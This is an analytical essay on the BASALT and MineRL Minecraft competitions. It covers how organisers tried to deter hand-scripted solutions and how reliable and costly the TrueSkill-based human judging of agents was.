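As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a current coding agent under BASALT's rules. Such an agent might write a good waterfall script, since it could choose an easy kind of waterfall and inspect its own screenshots. The village house would be harder because the script has to place many blocks accurately in an unfamiliar village. Existing tests make it plausible that an agent would succeed on some of the tasks, but they don't show how it would compare with GoUp or a person.

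### Is a model-written script hand engineering?

If the task changes to penning sheep, a team with a hand-written cave script has to write a new script, but a team with a good coding agent only has to change the task description. On this view, the coding agent is itself a general method, and its score on the cave task is some evidence of how well it would do on the sheep task.

Qiu and colleagues come close to this position. They count hand-written controllers among the human effort that doesn't carry over between games, and present self-improving agents as a way to have the agent do that work. The critic who debated Shah in 2021 might also have welcomed an entry that works from a description in words.

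One objection is that models have trained on much of the extensive writing about Minecraft, so a high score might reflect this knowledge and be a poor guide to how a household robot would perform. Astra's results on the unpublished dungeon game count against the strongest version of this objection, since it couldn't have read about that game. But Astra could practise the game repeatedly and see whether it had won, and building a beautiful waterfall has no win condition to check.

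Some of the hand engineering may also be in the tools. Mineflayer's programmers had already written routines to walk to a point, dig a block and craft an item. Faldor and colleagues added no Minecraft strategy of their own, but their agents relied on these routines. Under BASALT's rules, a coding agent would have to write most of them itself, so its score would depend less on human help.

The more serious objection is that BASALT is meant to compare ways of learning from human feedback. A coding agent that works from one paragraph receives no demonstrations or comparisons for the task. Its idea of a beautiful waterfall comes from what it learned earlier, partly from people's writing and pictures. Its score would measure how well it can infer what people want from a short description and then produce it. That is useful to know, especially for someone who plans to give an AI system short instructions,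 but it wouldn't help a researcher choose between two preference-learning algorithms.

Even the first kind of result requires knowing how the script was written. If a team submits only the finished program, judges can't tell whether a model wrote it from a paragraph or an engineer spent a month guiding the model. The organisers could check by giving the coding agent the task description and the game and having judges compare the script it writes, similar to how they checked trained agents.

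## Bans, disguised inputs and hidden tasks compared with vagueness

Organisers who don't want hand-written solutions can forbid them, as MineRL Diamond, BASALT's sister competition, did from 2019 onwards. The agent had to mine a diamond, and a program awarded points for each item along the way, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. With a goal this precise, entrants could still write rewards or scripts, so the organisers needed other deterrents.

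### Written bans and code review

AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for the 2021 competition required entrants to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge", and gave examples of what was and wasn't allowed. Entrants could reward an agent for seeing something new, but not for approaching a tree. An agent could learn when to switch between two sub-policies, but a programmer couldn't write the condition for switching, such as whether the agent was carrying a certain item. Entrants also couldn't combine actions into new ones, such as "walk forward for 2 seconds", or run a hand-made edge detector on the screen image.

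Both BASALT winners, KAIROS and GoUp, would have broken these rules. Both teams wrote the conditions for switching between stages by hand, and GoUp also used macros and a line-finding method.

A ban like this takes a lot of work to enforce. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that entrants asked many questions about it, often repeating them in different places. A committee also spent more hours than expected checking code for hand-written policies. The limits on training time and practice in the game caused no such trouble, because the organisers could measure both.

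By contrast, BASALT's organisers received hardly any questions about its rules in 2021. The comparison slightly favours BASALT, because it had only 271 submissions that year, compared with MineRL Diamond's 1,190. Fewer active entrants would probably have asked fewer questions under any rules.

Reviewers can also miss violations. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the original winner of the 2020 Diamond competition scored over 70, while the next best score was 39.55. The organisers later disqualified the winner for breaking the rules, but the paper doesn't specify which rule it broke.

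Even an honest entrant can't help using some knowledge of the game. *SEIHAI* (2021), a paper on the agent that inherited first place, describes how the team split the diamond task into five subtasks, following the order in which a player gets the items, and trained an agent for each. The team chose a structure that suits Minecraft but might not work for another game, although it didn't script any behaviour.

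### The same teams with and without a ban

In 2021 the Diamond organisers ran a restricted track, which kept the ban, and a permissive track, which allowed any technique short of modifying the game. Six teams reached the top ten in both the permissive track and the first round of the restricted track.

| Team | Permissive track | Restricted track, first round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 |
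| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 |

Every team scored higher without the ban, but WinOrGoHome's score was 61 times higher and PA-P's only 1.3 times higher. WinOrGoHome also ranked first of the six teams in the permissive track and last in the restricted one, although it improved to 22.97 in the restricted track's final round and finished second. The permissive leaderboard would therefore have misled a researcher who used it to choose a learning method.

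X3's entries are the clearest evidence about scripts. In the permissive track, its agent followed hand-written rules at every stage except chopping trees, which it learned by imitation. The agent made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before the diamond, in 70% of runs and obtained a diamond in 10%. No agent in the restricted track obtained a diamond.

Kanervisto and colleagues explain that rules worked so well for crafting because an agent has to craft each tool only once per episode. A learning algorithm therefore rarely encounters the right action, but a programmer can write it as a single if-then statement. Learning did better at finding a tree and walking up to it, which is much harder to program. The BASALT winners divided the work similarly, with scripts for rare actions and trained networks for recognising things.

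The gap between the tracks doesn't measure the effect of the ban alone. Agents in the restricted track could practise for only 8 million frames, while WinOrGoHome's permissive agent used 2.5 billion, about 310 times as many. That agent also learned its policy, though with hand-designed actions and rewards. The restricted track also disguised the agent's inputs, and teams may have put different amounts of effort into the two tracks.

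Still, the results suggest that a vague goal is a poor substitute for a ban. Under permissive rules, partly scripted agents did well whether the goal was to get a diamond or to make a beautiful waterfall. None of these competitions combined a vague goal with a ban on scripts, so they don't show whether vagueness would help when scripts are already banned.

The ban discouraged participation because it made the competition hard for anyone who wasn't already skilled in reinforcement learning. Kanervisto and colleagues found that the permissive track attracted newcomers, and they recommend running one alongside a restricted track that offers larger prizes.

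### Encoded inputs and actions

In 2019 the Diamond organisers tried to defeat task-specific code by changing the game's textures and actions before retraining the finalists' agents. Entrants still put a great deal of effort into simplifying the actions, and all of the top nine teams did so, for instance by removing actions that human experts almost never used.

For 2020 the organisers disguised the actions and the inventory. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe how they trained two neural networks for this. An encoder g turns an action or inventory reading y into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and a decoder f turns such a list back into an action or reading. Training minimised

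E[d(f(g(y)), y) + H₁(g(y))] + E[H₂(f(z))].

Here d measures how far the decoded action is from the original, so the first term ensures that every action has a code. H₁ penalises codes that fall outside the range −1 to 1. In the last term, z is a random list of 64 numbers, and H₂ penalises the decoder for turning z into an invalid action. As a result, almost any list an agent outputs will decode to an action the game can carry out.

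Normally, an entrant could make the agent craft a pickaxe by selecting the action with that name. With encoding, the entrant would have to find the right list of 64 numbers by experiment. The organisers changed the encoding for the final round, so a list copied into the code would stop working. The rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* page also banned any attempt to bypass the encoding.

Guss and colleagues claim that encoding "completely prevented" entrants from shaping actions or engineering features by hand. Many entrants instead used K-means clustering, which sorts recorded human actions into groups of similar ones and represents each group by its average. One team used 120 groups and another used 150, and their agents chose among these averages without anyone knowing what the actions meant. The organisers wanted general techniques like this, which would also work on recordings from another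 game. They present its use as a result of the encoding, but their own sample agents already used K-means, so some entrants may have copied it.

"Completely" is also too strong, because entrants still knew roughly what the codes contained. In 2021, WinOrGoHome trained its restricted agent with more weight on moments when the encoded observation changed sharply. The team knew the observation included the inventory and the item in the agent's hand, so even without decoding anything it could tell that a sharp change probably meant something important had happened.

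Guss and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that entrants knew they were playing Minecraft and chose methods to suit it. Guss and colleagues suggest also training each entry in a different environment. They left the screen image unencoded, partly to encourage research on learning from pixels.

Encoding would have done less for BASALT. A programmer couldn't have written "pour the water" directly, but KAIROS could still have built its pen by replaying a recording, because replaying actions doesn't require knowing what they are called. Image detectors would also still have worked, since the picture stays the same. A reward for a beautiful waterfall depends on that picture, so encoding wouldn't have made the reward harder to write.

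The disguise also makes legitimate solutions harder to develop. One 2020 team failed when it trained directly on the encoded actions and succeeded only after grouping them. The best score among 2020 entries that weren't disqualified was 39.55, compared with 61.61 in 2019, though the organisers had also cut the training time from six days to four and changed the hardware.

### Tasks withheld until testing

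A programmer can't script a solution to a task they don't know about. Unlike making the task vague, hiding it also lets the organisers keep a precise success test to themselves, so they don't need human judges.

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games, the agent receives no instructions and has to work out the goal of each game by playing. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the organisers released some games as a demonstration and kept two private sets. They use the semi-private set to test models that run on outside companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the fully private set for their competition. They deliberately left some of what the private games cover out of the public ones, so tuning an agent on the public games is less useful.

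A high score on the public games is therefore weak evidence of performance on the hidden ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games, but cautions that they show only mastery of the public set. Some of the models came out after the games became public and may have been trained on them.

However, hidden tasks usually share a format, and programmers can prepare for that format without seeing the tasks. An earlier ARC benchmark used static puzzles, 100 of them hidden. The 2020 entrants relied on brute-force search, in which a program tries large numbers of candidate solutions. The best entry solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

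Scoring rules can also allow scripted search in games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in which an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in each hidden game, and the number of actions only broke ties, so a hand-written exploration program could try many actions. The full benchmark compares the agent's efficiency with people's, which makes exhaustive search less rewarding.

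Hidden tasks also become less secret with repeated use. Four competitions used the same 100 hidden ARC puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores to entrants, and each score could reveal a little about the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* proposes using separate hidden sets for interim and final scores.

Hiding the games also doesn't control for differences in the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Better memory management could help with many long tasks, which would make it closer to a general method than to hand engineering. But researchers comparing models still have to use the same harness for each. Developers may not need to improve the harness by hand. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear gains on the public games from automatically revising the harness, including its tools and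 the agent's stored skills.

BASALT's organisers could have kept a task hidden until entrants had submitted their training code, then supplied recordings and human feedback and trained each agent themselves. This would have ruled out KAIROS's waterfall script, but not a coding agent that writes a script after reading the task description. The organisers would also have needed new tasks and new recordings for every competition.

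### Averaging over tasks and retraining finalists

BASALT's organisers hoped that scoring teams on four tasks would discourage code written for just one. It didn't in 2021, when KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. This was partly because the organisers averaged scores, so an enormous lead on one task could make up for mediocre results on the others. If they had averaged each team's ranks across the tasks instead, obsidian would have come first with an average rank of 1.75, and KAIROS fourth with 5.1.

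Averaging places ignores the size of a lead, and on the house task, where the scores were almost equal, the places would have been mostly noise. It also wouldn't have changed the winner in 2022, because GoUp was the best entrant on three tasks and second on the other. Requiring four tasks at most quadruples the work of scripting, and GoUp was willing to do that work. Entrants also had to build and submit four agents, which Shah and colleagues list among the reasons the submission system was difficult to use.

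Retraining the finalists guards against a team that secretly trains an agent with data from inside the simulator, then submits clean training code and claims that it produced the agent. Shah and colleagues explain in the proposal for the first competition that rerunning the code would expose this, because the new agent would behave differently. The cap of four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback kept retraining affordable. It was also meant to stop the team with the largest network and the most feedback from winning automatically, and to favour methods that use feedback efficiently.

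None of this stops scripts, because retraining leaves a script unchanged and the cap mainly limits learning. In 2022 the organisers also limited each submission to 30 megabytes of data and public models, not counting what they had supplied, but a script is far smaller than that.

Retraining is a stronger deterrent when the organisers first change the environment, as they did for MineRL Diamond. Code that depends on the original textures or action codes then fails, and that competition ranked teams by their retrained agents' scores. Retraining takes a lot of computing. In 2019, 13 teams could each submit up to five training programs to run for six days each, for a total of up to 390 machine-days. The organisers couldn't shorten a run by using faster machines, and the results came late.

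### Research prizes and the gap between intent and leaderboard

In their retrospective on the 2022 BASALT competition, Milani and colleagues write that one of the biggest questions for organisers is how to align a competition's intent with its evaluation metrics. To avoid the work of enforcing strict rules, they allowed any method and added separate prizes for research merit.

Five advisers each awarded $1,000 to one team after reading about its approach and watching its agent. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, one chose KAIROS and none chose GoUp. The advisers generally preferred elegant, ambitious approaches, even when the agents scored poorly. KAIROS and KABasalt, which both tried to learn from preferences, had come ninth and eleventh out of eleven teams.

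The ranking still paid more than the research prizes, with GoUp receiving $7,000 for first place and KABasalt $2,000 for its two research prizes. The largest prize, according to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, was $100,000 for an agent that matched people on at least three of the four tasks. It was also open to any method, though no agent came close. A team that expected to do well with scripts therefore had little financial reason to choose preference learning.

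A research prize has to reward the method, not just a different kind of behaviour. In 2021 the organisers gave the prize for the most human-like agent, as judged by human raters, to KAIROS's partly scripted agent. They gave a separate prize for creative research to NotYourRL, which had tried to learn a reward function.

Judging methods requires experts, who may disagree about what is interesting. Milani and colleagues accept this, and say organisers can adjust the balance between the ranking and the research prizes. They also recommend giving entrants more varied example agents, so that teams can see what the organisers want and start from working code. That might reduce the gap more than prizes do, because preference learning took a lot of work to set up. KABasalt's main contribution was getting OpenAI's pretrained model to work with existing libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning.

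### Relying on embarrassment

For the standing benchmark, where nobody inspects the code, Shah relied on researchers being too embarrassed to publish special-case heuristics. He also pointed out that science already relies on researchers to report their results honestly.

Some evidence supports this norm. Kanervisto and colleagues describe the high-scoring permissive entries in MineRL Diamond as less academically interesting than the restricted ones, and BASALT's advisers did not select GoUp. A paper that presented only a hand-written waterfall script would probably not be well received.

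But most hand engineering is less obvious than that. Embarrassment evidently didn't stop researchers from claiming to solve ObtainDiamond with the help of the game state or heavily reworked actions, or the KAIROS team from presenting its scripts as a contribution. Shah's comparison with honest reporting is only partly convincing, because adding a few hand-made parts to a learning system isn't clearly wrong in the way that making up a result is. It is a matter of degree, and each part can look like a reasonable practical choice.

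Coding agents weaken the norm further. A paper in which a model writes special-case heuristics can be respectable as a study of the model, and several groups published such work in 2026. The norm also has little effect on companies, which can announce a high score without publishing a paper on how they got it.

### What each deterrent blocks

A ban or an encoding can stop entrants from using a reward function that would be easy to write, while a vague goal recreates the situation in which people need human feedback. That is a reason to keep vague goals even if they do little to stop scripts. The table compares the deterrents, with hand-written rewards counted alongside success predicates.

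| Deterrent | Predicates blocked | Scripts blocked | Cost to organisers | Cost to entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | Most, especially if entrants have only pixels | Few, though a high score takes more work | Human judges | Hard to tell whether a change helped |
| Written ban with code review | Those that reviewers notice | Those that reviewers notice | Many hours of review and questions | Uncertainty about the rules, and a higher barrier to entry |
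| Encoded inputs and actions | Those that read the inventory, but not the image | Those that name actions, but not replays | Building the encoding and changing it for the final round | Harder training and debugging |
| Hidden tasks | Those written for a particular task | Those written in advance, but not general search or coding agents | New tasks, and keeping them secret | No practice on the real task |
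| Averaging over four tasks | None | None, though scripting takes up to four times the work | More recordings and judging | Four agents to build |
| Retraining under a cap | Those that secretly use simulator data | None, unless the environment changes first | Computing, staff time and delays | Less computing and feedback for learning |
| Research prizes | None | None, though other methods can also win money | Prize money and experts' time | A short write-up |
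| Academic norms | Some crude ones in published papers | Some crude ones in published papers | Almost none | Almost none |

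## How human comparisons replace the success test, and how reliable they are

A BASALT score depends on which people judge the agents, how many comparisons they make and how the organisers combine their answers.

### From two videos to a rating

The organisers run every finished agent in the same fixed set of Minecraft worlds, ten per task in 2022, and record what it does. For a given task, they then show a judge videos of two agents in the same world, so that neither has an easier map. The judge reads the task description, answers the task-specific questions and says which agent did better overall, or calls a draw. In 2022 the judge also had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters.

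The judges could have given each agent a mark out of ten instead, as GDMC's judges do. Milani and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because it is unclear how to mark a partly completed task or keep marks consistent between agents. Judges can compare two agents without a shared standard, but the comparison doesn't show whether the better of two waterfalls is any good.

The organisers turn the comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers built to match players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, assume that each player has a fixed skill s but performs a little better or worse each time. The performance follows a normal distribution centred on s, with standard deviation β. A player wins if their performance beats the opponent's by more than a margin ε, and a smaller gap is a draw. If d is the first player's lead in skill,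 s₁ − s₂, then

P(first player wins) = Φ((d − ε) / (√2 β))

P(draw) = Φ((ε − d) / (√2 β)) − Φ((−ε − d) / (√2 β)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the formula includes √2 because both players' performances vary. The table uses the standard β of 25/6, or about 4.17 points, and a draw margin at which two equal players draw 30% of the time.

| Lead in skill | Win | Draw | Loss |
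|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 2 points | 48% | 28% | 23% |
| 4 points | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 8 points | 83% | 12% | 4% |

*The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) describes β as the lead that gives a player an 80% chance of winning, but the formula gives 76% if draws are impossible.

TrueSkill estimates each player's skill from match results. In the standard settings, every player starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of about 8.3. Each result shifts the estimates towards values that would have made that result more likely. If one new player beats another and draws are impossible, the winner's estimate rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2. A result that was already likely under the current estimates changes them much less.

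A draw pulls the two skill estimates together, more strongly when the draw margin ε is small. Herbrich and colleagues set ε from the share of draws in their data. If organisers expected few draws and got many, their ε would be too small and the draws would pull the ratings too close together.

The organisers pick the pair of agents whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. The two usually have similar ratings, because a judge who compares an expert with a random agent will rarely report anything surprising. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the same rule suits online games, where players also want close matches.

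TrueSkill also assumes that a single number describes an agent's skill at a task. Suppose judges prefer A's waterfall to B's because it is taller, B's to C's because it is in a better location, and C's to A's because its picture is better. No three scores can represent that cycle, so the system would rate the agents about equal. Cycles like this seem more likely on a task that combines several vague qualities than in a shooting game with a clear winner.

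### How the final formula decided the 2021 winner

Each agent has a separate rating for each task, and the organisers have to combine the four. They convert an agent's rating x on a task to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ is the mean of all the agents' ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation. They then average the four results. Without the division, a task on which the ratings happened to be widely spread would dominate the average.

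The denominator is never less than 1. If all the agents do equally badly on a task, their ratings differ only by chance, and dividing by a tiny σ would make those differences large. The proposal for the 2021 competition didn't include this minimum, which Shah and colleagues explain in their retrospective.

If the floor didn't apply to a task, the scores on that task must have a standard deviation of 1. In the published 2021 scores, the standard deviations are 1.00 for the waterfall, 0.75 for the animal pen, 0.55 for FindCave and 0.09 for the house, so the floor applied to at least three of the four tasks.

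It also decided who won. Dividing by σ on every task, as the proposal had planned, would have given these averages:

| Team | With the floor | Without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Without the floor, KAIROS would have come fourth. Part of obsidian's gain would have come from the house task, where its score would have risen from 0.15 to 1.64, the kind of inflated difference the floor is meant to prevent. But obsidian would still have beaten KAIROS if the organisers had dropped the floor and ignored the house task. Any floor below about 0.9 would have made obsidian the winner.

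Some floor is clearly sensible, but there is no strong reason to set it at 1 rather than 0.8. The organisers had to choose the value themselves because judging could not determine it.

The ratings were also uncertain. Shah and colleagues report that TrueSkill's own estimate of the standard deviation was typically around 0.7 for each submission.

If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an average of four such ratings has an uncertainty of about 0.35, and the gap between two averages has one of about 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so the probability that it was really the better of the two, by the organisers' own formula, is about 55%. This agrees with the organisers' view that a second evaluation could reorder the top three. They saw a large difference between those three teams and the rest, but the gap between third and fourth place was 0.50, about the same as its uncertainty.

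### What the judging cost

Before the first competition, Shah and colleagues expected human evaluation to cost about $100 per submission, which they considered too expensive to repeat during the competition, so they planned to pay judges only at the end. The evaluation was still slow. The organisers announced the winners about a week before the workshop for presenting the results, and advised future organisers to allow three months for evaluation.

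In 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an approval rate of 99% and a score of at least 65% on a short quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer and estimated that each would take 15 minutes.

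Milani and colleagues removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, because the written justifications were copied or irrelevant or showed other signs of carelessness. This left 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers, who spent 273 hours on them. They report that the justifications helped substantially in finding bad answers. This check would be weaker today, because a careless worker can have a language model write a plausible reason in seconds.

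| Task | Valid comparisons | Average time | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 5.0 minutes | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 4.9 minutes | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 5.3 minutes | 44% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 6.3 minutes | 44% |

The comparisons cost $14,849 in total, or about $4.87 per valid comparison. The judges compared 17 agents, including the human experts and the baselines, at about $870 per agent. That is nearly nine times the amount planned for 2021, but the judges also answered several questions about each pair of videos in addition to giving an overall verdict.

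Seventeen agents form 136 pairs, or 544 over four tasks. The judges made an average of 5.6 comparisons per pair per task, and fewer for pairs that counted as uninformative under the selection rule. Five or six verdicts are too few to rank two agents reliably. TrueSkill can rank them more reliably because it also uses indirect evidence. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, then A is probably better than B, even if no judge has compared them.

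Each agent took part in about 90 comparisons per task. Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in two-player matches, and up to three times as many under conditions such as frequent draws. Ninety is well above that, but Microsoft's goal is to match players with reasonably fair opponents, which requires less precision than deciding which of two similar agents deserves a prize.

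The judges may also have worked too fast on the house task. On average, people who recorded demonstrations took 391 seconds to build a house, while judges took 375 seconds to watch two videos and answer nine questions. Some agents may have finished early, but a judge who compared two videos as long as the human demonstrations must have skipped ahead or sped them up. A judge who skipped to the end could still see which house looked better, but could miss an agent breaking a neighbour's wall halfway through.

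### Why draws fell

Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, compared with 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues see this drop as support for the new arrangement, but they warn that the change of judges might explain it, since the 2021 organisers used a small group of hired contractors.

Several other things changed at the same time. The 2022 agents started from a model that could already walk around Minecraft, so judges had more behaviour to compare. The 2022 comparisons also included the two experts and the random agent. At least one of these three appears in 45 of the 136 possible pairs, and most of those pairs should be easy to decide. Requiring judges to justify each choice may also have had an effect, though its direction isn't obvious.

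The figures don't show which of these explanations is right. The organisers could have tested this by showing some of the 2021 videos to the 2022 judges. If the new judges had also called 80% of them a draw, better agents would be the likely reason for the change.

A low draw rate alone doesn't show that the judging is good, since a judge who flips a coin never calls a draw. Many draws are correct, for example when neither agent has built anything that resembles a house. But such a draw does little to establish which method is more promising.

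A better measure of reliability would be how often two judges give the same answer about the same two videos. Milani and colleagues published the individual answers but don't report this figure in their analysis. The design also makes it hard to estimate, because with ten worlds per task, the judges made an average of 0.56 comparisons per pair of videos and probably saw most pairs once or not at all. Spreading the judges' time over many pairs is efficient for ranking agents, but it leaves little evidence of how often judges agree. Organisers could have ten judges compare each of a few dozen pairs.

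The judges might agree well on some tasks and badly on others. Whether a pen contains two cows is a matter of fact, so a disagreement about it usually means that someone wasn't paying attention. But two careful judges can disagree about which waterfall is more beautiful. A single agreement figure for all four tasks would mix carelessness with differences in taste, and organisers can screen out only the carelessness.

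### How many comparisons it takes to separate two agents

Draws make judging more expensive because a draw doesn't favour either agent. Suppose two agents are compared directly on one task, and the first wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't draws. If the agents were equally good, the share of wins in n decisive comparisons would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n around 50%. At the usual 5% level, the result counts as a real difference if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations away. So

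0.10 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 96.

If 80% of comparisons are draws, judges need about 480 comparisons to get 96 decisive ones. If 30% are draws, they need about 137. The table repeats the calculation for closer and more lopsided contests.

| Split of decisive answers | No draws | 30% draws | 80% draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 384 | 549 | 1,921 |
| 60 to 40 | 96 | 137 | 480 |
| 70 to 30 | 24 | 34 | 120 |

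At the 2022 price per valid comparison, judging one pair of agents on one task would cost about $2,300 with 480 comparisons or about $670 with 137.

Even these numbers are too low, because they are the minimum for an observed split of 60 to 40 to count as significant. If the first agent's true share is 60%, the observed share will fall below that about half the time, and the organisers will miss a real difference. To detect it 80% of the time, they need about 194 decisive comparisons, which means 277 comparisons in total at a 30% draw rate and 970 at an 80% draw rate.

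TrueSkill's use of indirect evidence reduces the number of direct comparisons needed, as long as a single skill number describes the agents. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many.

A contest like BASALT can reliably identify an agent that is far ahead or far behind. In 2022, GoUp scored well above UniTeam and far below the experts. But the contest can't reliably rank the teams in the middle. Four of them averaged between −0.15 and −0.25, so a researcher who chose a method based on their ranks would be relying largely on chance.

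### Errors that extra judges don't remove

The calculation above covers only noise, which is random variation in the judges' answers. One judge may be tired and another may like tall waterfalls, but such differences tend to cancel out as more people answer. Bias is an error in the same direction from most of the judges, so adding more judges doesn't remove it.

For example, suppose two agents build houses that suit the village equally well, but judges prefer one agent 60% of the time because it moves the camera more smoothly. After 96 decisive comparisons, the organisers would wrongly conclude that this agent builds better houses. After 1,000, they would estimate its win rate at 60%, give or take 3 points, and be more confident in that conclusion.

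The 2022 form may have encouraged this bias by asking which player seemed more human-like immediately before asking which had done the task better overall. The waterfall form also still told judges that a player takes the picture by throwing a snowball, though the 2022 agents had no snowball and had to end the episode instead. A judge who took the instruction literally would have concluded that nobody had taken a picture. But another question asked whether the video ended while the player was looking at its waterfall, so many judges probably worked out that ending the episode counted as taking the picture.

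Organisers can turn some biases into noise. If judges tend to favour the video on the left, showing each agent on the left half the time cancels the effect on average. Organisers can't do the same for a preference that depends on the agent's own behaviour, such as how it moves the camera.

A large number of comparisons can also come from a small number of people. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for providing the thousands of comparisons needed in 2021. In 2022, about ten of the 65 workers gave more than 100 answers each and together gave at least a third of the total. If two of those ten disliked flat roofs, their preference would affect the scores. TrueSkill doesn't record who gave each answer, so it treats 300 answers from one person as if they came from 300 people, and its uncertainties are probably too small.

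The small number of worlds also limits reliability. If each agent had one video per world, its 90 or so comparisons on a task used the same ten videos about nine times each. An agent that would find a cave in half of all possible worlds will, on average, find one in five out of ten. But the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6, so three or seven wouldn't be surprising. Extra judges only make the assessment of those ten videos more precise. To learn how good the agent is in general, the organisers would have to record it in more worlds, which takes only computing time, and give each judge a different video.

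In their proposal, Shah and colleagues didn't consider judges' bias a major problem for the competition. In their view, entrants should aim to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers care about. Judges who love tall waterfalls aren't making a mistake, because their taste defines the goal. The organisers added that in real applications, the judgements would have to match what is actually valuable.

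This is a fair answer if entrants can find out what the judges like. The organisers ran a public leaderboard throughout the competition, which was meant to make this possible.

### A leaderboard that misled its users

The organisers couldn't afford to pay for judging on the public leaderboard, so they relied on volunteers. Entrants had to compare other teams' agents before submitting a second or later agent of their own. The organisers also invited Minecraft players to help and held a lottery with five prizes for people who submitted evaluations.

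They expected each new set of four agents to require one or two hours of comparisons. At the 2022 judges' pace, that is about 11 to 22 comparisons, or three to six per task, which is far too few to place an agent accurately. The entrants who supplied the judgements were also competing with the teams they judged.

Shah and colleagues report in their retrospective that the final leaderboard's ranking was completely different from the public one's. An entrant who used the public ranking to decide what to work on might have dropped a good idea or kept a bad one. The organisers recommended that future contests make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it.

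Entrants could have tested whether a change improved their agent by comparing videos of the old and new versions themselves. If the new version wins 60% of decisive comparisons and 30% of all comparisons are draws, the test takes about 137 comparisons, or 12 hours of watching videos. At 2021's draw rate, it takes about 43 hours. If the new version wins 70% of decisive comparisons, the test takes only about three hours with 30% draws. A team without a reward function can therefore detect large improvements but not the small ones that much of machine learning consists of accumulating.

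Team members would also have to guess what the official judges wanted. A team that has worked on waterfalls for three months may notice details that a stranger who spends five minutes on two videos would miss.

Human judging produces more useful feedback than a score alone. One 2022 judge preferred a player who had built a house but noted that it used the wrong type of block, which shows the team what to fix. The organisers collected the judges' reasons between November 2022 and January 2023, after the submission deadline, so entrants in that competition couldn't act on them. Anyone working on the standing benchmark can use them.

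Milani and colleagues also ran a program that classified the tone of the reasons as positive, neutral or negative. Tone was a poor guide to quality. The reasons were positive in 63% of comparisons involving the random agent and 74% of those involving GoUp, a difference that wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This isn't surprising, because judges often praise one player and criticise the other in the same sentence.

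### Scores from different years

KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67, and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73. We can't tell from these averages which agent was better, because the ratings and the rescaling both depend on the other agents in the same competition.

The 2022 house scores show how much a team's score depends on who else is in the comparison. The experts and the random agent stretch the scale and push the entrants together in the middle. If the published scores were rescaled using only the listed teams and the cloned baseline, GoUp's score would rise from 1.11 to about 3.0 for the same houses, provided the floor didn't apply.

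If the 2021 winner had also played in 2022, its two scores would have shown how the two years' scales were related. Even the cloned baselines were different, because the 2022 version was built on OpenAI's pretrained model. Milani and colleagues report that the agents improved between the competitions, but without an agent in common, the scores can't show by how much.

The 2023 benchmark release largely solves this for later work. It includes the 2022 recordings and judgements for all 17 agents, so a researcher can have judges compare a new agent with the old ones. Giving the new agent as many comparisons as the others had would take about 360 judgements over the four tasks, or 32 hours, and cost roughly $1,750. Researchers could afford this for a final result, but not for checking every experiment.

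Judges' standards can change even when the recordings of the agents are fixed. People used to more capable agents might judge a crooked fence more harshly or call more draws between weak attempts. Researchers could check for this by having new judges repeat a sample of the old comparisons.

### A repeatable score for the wrong goal

A program would avoid most of these problems because it would give the same video the same score every time, even years later, at almost no cost. Shah and colleagues still accept human judging because they expect a hard-coded measure to have the same weakness as a hand-written reward, namely that an agent optimising a rough proxy can end up working against the designer's intention.

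A program that scored waterfalls by counting the blocks of falling water in the final view would rank the agents identically on every run, but it would always place a tall column of water down a bare stone post above a smaller fall in a wooded valley. Entrants would soon build such posts to raise their scores. The judges' ranking might change from one week to the next, but the organisers can reduce its random errors by paying for more comparisons, whereas rerunning the program would not reduce its error.

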